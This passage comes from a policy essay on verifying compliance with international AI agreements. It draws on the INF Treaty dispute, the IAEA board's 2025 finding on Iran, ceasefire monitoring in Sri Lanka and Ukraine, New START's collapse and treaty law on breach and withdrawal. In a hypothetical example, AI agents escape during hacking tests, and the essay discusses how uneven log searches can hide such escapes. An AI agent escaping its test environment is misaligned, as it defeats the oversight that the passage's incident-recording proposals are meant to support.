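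Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how the United States thought Russia had broken the treaty in a statement published by his office, ODNI. The treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might have looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

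This argument depends on the two tests having used the same missile, and the United States kept most of its evidence for that secret. Russian officials said the missile could not fly more than 500 kilometres. The Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed a violation, but VOA also cites the head of an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, who thought the American evidence could only be indirect.

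The treaty's commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). It met again in December 2017, but neither session settled anything. Russia made counter-charges here too. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the main one, which concerned American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. The sites use the same kind of launcher that American warships can use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that visible differences showed the land-based launchers could not fire them.

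An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested a way to test the Russian denial. Russia would show a 9M729 to American experts under procedures agreed in the commission, and the experts would examine features that limit its range, such as the size of the fuel tank, without seeing unrelated secrets. In January 2019, Russia instead invited foreign military attachés to look at the missile near its launcher outside Moscow, RFE/RL reported. The United States stayed away, arguing that a display could not show how far the missile flew, and left the treaty that August.

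In October 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed mutual inspections. According to Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, the Americans could check that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, and Russia could check the launchers in Romania and Poland. By then the treaty had ended, and visits to Kaliningrad would not have shown whether the missile had ever violated it.

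Both sides could see the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but in the INF dispute the decisive evidence was in secret intelligence and inside the missile. Many AI disputes would resemble the INF dispute. If B accuses a company in A of training a forbidden model, the company can give a demonstration that proves as little as the display of the missile near Moscow did. The agreement should therefore specify in advance which tests a disputed model must undergo, who runs them, and how the examiners confirm that they have the right model.

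### The nuclear agency's board and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency assigns collecting evidence and judging compliance to different bodies, whereas the consultative commissions left both jobs with the parties. The agency's inspectors collect evidence and its director general reports on it. A board of 35 member states decides by majority vote whether a country has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, which requires the country to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it.

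The board made such a finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and the agency had spent about six years asking where the uranium came from and where it had gone. In a report at the end of May, the director general, Rafael Grossi, concluded that Iran's answers were not technically credible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution finding that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It passed by 19 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso voting against and 11 countries abstaining.

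Russia and China called the resolution political, and the vote did partly follow alliances. But anyone who distrusted the vote could still read the agency's report, which set out the samples, the questions and Iran's replies. The finding was also narrower than many people assumed. Iran had not explained the uranium, which was itself a breach. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Grossi said a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

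Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and in July it suspended cooperation. Inspectors could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which had been about 440 kilograms before the war. The bombing did far more than the vote to end the inspections. Still, a country may cut off access in response to a finding, so a board should consider what evidence it would lose.

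When an AI agreement has only two parties, there is no neutral majority to decide whether one of them broke it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty whose executive council would start with just the United States and China. A party that suspects another of a breach could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to give access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could veto a visit to its own territory.

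Scher and colleagues modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite voting rule. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop them within 12 hours. Even so, no member has ever requested one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. For a two-member council, the nearest equivalent to the convention's rule is to let each country demand a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's approval. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country.

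### Ceasefire monitors in Sri Lanka and Ukraine

In February 2002 the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, signed a ceasefire and invited five Nordic countries to monitor it. The agreement gave the head of the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission final authority over what its text meant. Anyone could complain to the mission. Local committees, with two members from each side and a foreign chair, dealt with complaints in their districts. The mission ruled on whether there had been a violation and who was responsible.

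The mission then published the totals. By the end of April 2007, it had ruled that the Tigers had committed about 3,800 violations and the government about 350. The Tigers' most common violation was recruiting children.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. Its staff and cameras recorded the times and places of explosions, bursts of gunfire and other signs of shooting, and the mission reported them every day. It counted more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, about 300,000 in 2019 and about 94,000 in 2021. It did not generally state which side was responsible, but its reports often gave the direction of fire or the angle of a crater, so readers could sometimes work this out.

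The OSCE had good reason to avoid assigning blame. All 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine, had to approve the mission's mandate, and monitors who blamed one side every day might soon have lost their access or their mandate. As a result, a side could break the ceasefire hundreds of times without a finding against it. Russia refused to extend the mission in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Nordic monitors' reports were more useful for learning who had broken the ceasefire, but their rulings could not make the parties keep it. War had resumed by 2006, when the Tigers forced out the monitors from Denmark, Finland and Sweden because the European Union, to which those countries belong, had listed the Tigers as terrorists. The Sri Lankan government ended the ceasefire in January 2008.

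### Why totals mislead

The Tigers may well have been worse than the government, but the 11-to-1 ratio in the Sri Lankan figures cannot measure how much worse, because the mission counted acts of very different gravity. In August 2006 gunmen killed 17 local employees of the French charity Action Against Hunger in the town of Muttur. The mission held the security forces responsible, but the government denied that they were. A count of violations can give such a massacre no more weight than the abduction of one teenager. The totals also depended on complaints, and people complain less when they fear reprisals or doubt that complaining will help.

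In the Ukrainian figures, a violation could be a single explosion or a burst of rifle fire, so a night of shooting could add more violations to the count than an artillery strike on a village. The monitors also missed whatever their cameras and patrols could not cover, and most of the restrictions on their movement were in areas held by Russian-backed forces. A fall in the count from one year to the next might mean that there was less fighting, as it largely did after a new truce in July 2020, or that monitors had fewer places to observe it from.

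A shared AI record would be open to the same mistakes. Suppose companies in countries A and B run 100,000 hacking tests a year in each country, and agents escape in 100 tests in each. Companies in A search the logs of 90,000 tests, and those in B search 25,000.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes that occurred | 100 | 100 |
| Tests searched | 90,000 | 25,000 |
| Escapes found and reported | 90 | 25 |
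| Escapes per 1,000 tests searched | 1 | 1 |

A reader who saw only the reported escapes would think A's companies were almost four times as careless, when they had only searched more tests. Publishing the number of tests searched corrects this, as long as the companies did not choose which logs to search. The parties should also group entries by severity. Otherwise a company that reports every harmless near miss will look worse than one that hides a serious escape.

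### From a question to a remedy

Most evidence that an AI agreement was broken will be ambiguous, at least at first. An unexplained gap in the compute accounts may come from a secret training run or a bad estimate. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity, starting with a request for clarification. Inspectors could then investigate further by checking more chips or interviewing more staff at the site, and after that they could seek more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, the party that suspects a breach could demand that the other switch off some of its computing clusters during the investigation.

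The table applies this kind of procedure to the disputed deadline in the hospital case. The reply times come from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Because AI develops so quickly, they halved the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. The other deadlines are only examples.

| Step | In the hospital case | Standard of proof | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, day 0 | B asks why A sent its notification four days after the alarm. | A specific discrepancy in the record | A, if B sends so many queries that they amount to spying |
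| Reply, day 5 | A acknowledges the query within 36 hours and explains the delay within five days, with documents. | A supports each claim with a record, or states that it has none | The company, which may need longer to investigate |
| Added access, day 15 | The inspector reads the company's internal messages from 3 to 5 March. | Reasonable suspicion: concrete grounds to think that a breach may have occurred | A and the company, which fear losing secrets |
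| Provisional finding, day 45 | A panel decides when the 72 hours began. A has 30 days to contest the result. | More likely than not | A, if the evidence is close to even |
| Remedy, day 75 | A improves its alarm procedures and accepts two extra inspections. | More likely than not for small, reversible remedies; clear and convincing evidence for severe ones | B, if A controls the evidence that B needs |

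The standard should rise from step to step because mistakes become more expensive. A party should act when the probability of a breach exceeds

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

Suppose inspecting an innocent company does 1 unit of harm, and failing to inspect a guilty one does 9. Inspection is worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If suspending the agreement by mistake does 9 units of harm, and failing to suspend it after a breach does 3, suspending it is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is above 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%.

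The parties will disagree about the standard of proof. A government that expects to be accused will want near certainty at every step, and it can cite the International Court of Justice, which requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against a state. A government that expects to be the accuser will point out that the other side holds the logs, so a high standard rewards hiding them. Both arguments are reasonable, and the governments can compromise more easily before either knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. One compromise is to keep the high standard for severe remedies but let the panel draw an adverse inference, meaning it may assume that a withheld document would have hurt the party withholding it. As Iraq's obstruction of inspectors showed, such an inference can be wrong, so it should not be enough by itself to justify a severe remedy.

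Governments can also honestly disagree about whether a standard like "more likely than not" has been met. In the earlier calculation, one government was 67% sure of a breach after the alarm, while the other was only 15% sure after the same alarm. Either a neutral panel has to decide, or the agreement has to state the standard in terms of evidence, such as two independent sources. The panel could have one member from each country and a third chosen jointly when the agreement was signed. If the governments will not accept a casting vote, the members could publish the agreed facts with their separate conclusions, which would at least show outsiders where the disagreement begins.

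A shared record needs separate terms for provisional conclusions. The US government's yearly reports on arms control distinguish a violation from conduct that "raises questions". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* describes a report in which the US accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty but said only that Russia's nuclear tests raised questions about its compliance with a duty to notify. An entry in a shared record could likewise move from "under query" to "provisional breach" and then to "breach" or "cleared". Recording it as a breach from the start would unfairly harm a party that later proved its innocence.

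Several weak cases may together make a strong one. Suppose A's companies have ten unexplained gaps in their test logs in one year, each with a 40% chance of hiding a breach. No single gap meets the standard for a provisional finding, but if the gaps are unrelated, the chance that at least one hides a breach is over 99%. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a party from cheating in many small, ambiguous steps. One such penalty would be an extra inspection for every two unexplained gaps. The panel should first rule out a common cause, such as a faulty recorder.

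Switching off computing clusters is hard to place in this sequence because it would stop a violation at those clusters immediately, but it could also cost the company a great deal and might be what a commercial rival wanted. The agreement could allow a pause of a few days on reasonable suspicion, after which the accuser would need a provisional finding to extend it.

### When a breach is serious enough to end a treaty

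Most breaches call for a correction, but international law allows a party to suspend or end a treaty if the other side commits a material breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines this as an unjustified repudiation of the whole treaty, or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

In a treaty between two states, the victim of a material breach may suspend or terminate all or part of it. In a treaty with more members, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a member that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Under another rule, which suits arms control, any of the other members may suspend its own obligations if one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. A limit on AI training would probably qualify,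 because one country's secret project could remove everyone else's reason for restraint.

Before a party stops complying, it must notify the others and normally wait three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A party also may not act on a breach that it only expects. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube together, but Hungary abandoned its part of the work and Czechoslovakia began an alternative scheme that would divert the river. Hungary announced the end of the treaty in May 1992, five months before the diversion. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the diversion was unlawful but that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty. If a company in A has bought chips for a forbidden training run but has not started it, B can query the purchase, but it cannot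 call the planned run a material breach.

The definition depends on the importance of the provision as well as the gravity of the conduct, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is material. A's notification in the hospital case was at most 31 hours late. If prompt notification is essential to the agreement, B could argue that even this delay was material. The parties can avoid this argument by listing examples in the agreement. They might class one late notification as an ordinary breach, and deliberately hiding an intrusion or running an undeclared data centre as a material one.

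The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements between states, so it would not apply to the White House Accord with American companies or to the unwritten understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law. China and Russia are parties to it.

### What happened to the New START record

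New START shows what happens to a shared record when one side stops contributing. The treaty had given the United States and Russia a common list of each other's nuclear forces. Inspections had not resumed after the pandemic when, in August 2022, Russia told the United States that it would not admit inspectors, complaining that sanctions made it hard for its own teams to travel. Russia also called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission planned for November. In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in breach on both points, but did not accuse it of having too many warheads.

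Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, so Russian officials relied on general treaty law. They cited American support for Ukraine and accused the United States of a material breach over bombers and submarine launchers that it had converted and no longer counted. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and no body had the authority to settle the dispute.

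Russia promised to stay within the limits and kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped sending the six-monthly updates and the treaty's other notifications. The United States responded by withholding its own detailed data in March and most of its notifications in June. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures meant to persuade Russia to return.

The old entries went out of date. The last Russian figures, for 1 September 2022, showed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. At the earlier rate of almost six notifications a day, the two countries would have exchanged more than 6,000 in the treaty's last three years. Without those notifications, neither country could follow an individual missile from the factory to a base, or tell whether a missile in a satellite image was new or already known to it. Both could still count silos and submarines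 by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. The State Department told Congress in early 2025 that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, although it thought any excess would have been small.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not restore inspections or the exchange of data. Such a promise can still restrain both countries if each can see enough with its own satellites. Satellites show much less about AI, so a limit on AI without shared data would be close to an unverified promise.

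The treaty's end also shows that countries can stop supplying data long before they stop observing the limits. An AI agreement could protect the record with a separate clause that stays in force during a dispute. Under the Vienna Convention, states that have suspended a treaty must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. The parties could apply this rule to their record by agreeing that nobody deletes logs, both sides keep publishing signed roots, and a country that stops sending reports still logs their hashes on time and stores the reports for later delivery.

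### Leaving an AI agreement

Withdrawal differs from breach because a party that gives proper notice is using a right the treaty gives it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None stated conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt mainly with members that wanted to leave early, often letting them cite "extraordinary events" that threatened their supreme interests. The other members may dispute such a claim. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many countries still do not recognise the withdrawal.

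Finke and Scher and colleagues would both let a country leave an AI agreement because of extraordinary events, but on very different terms.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible extension of two | Unlimited |
| Notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 12 months |
| Duties during the notice period | None specified | Hand over or disable all large groups of AI chips, under supervision |
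| After withdrawal | The country is free of the limits | Others may still use sanctions, sabotage or force to stop it from developing superintelligence |

Finke chose a four-month notice period by imagining that a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and respond before the outsider finished building. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a member might leave to race ahead, so they want a full year to make sure it can't.

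The longer period protects the other countries better, but only if the departing country cooperates. A government leaving to build more powerful AI has little reason to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and mention stronger methods, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Countries may refuse to sign an agreement that is so hard to leave. Finke's terms are easier to accept but leave the other countries little time. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that resumed work after two years needed 5.7 months to catch up with the leader. If the follower gave four months' notice and waited until it ran out before resuming work, the leader would have less than ten months' warning before the follower caught up.

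The notice period should be at least long enough to finish an open dispute. The procedure in the table takes 75 days, so four months would be enough. Without such a rule, a party accused of a breach could leave before the panel reported. In the INF dispute, both sides eventually left with their accusations unresolved. The departing country should also have to make a final declaration, open any sealed entries that the others have already queried, and preserve its evidence for a fixed time. If it later wanted to return, the parties would then have a starting point for checking what it had done while outside the agreement.

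Finke also considers using incident records to decide when to relax the limits. If AI systems caused few incidents for several years, the parties might allow larger training runs. Finke regards a low number of incidents as weak evidence of safety, because more powerful systems could fail in new ways. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A party that wanted the limits lifted would have an incentive to leave incidents out of the record. The parties would therefore do better to record how many searches and audits each side had completed, and what they found, than to reward a low number of reported incidents.
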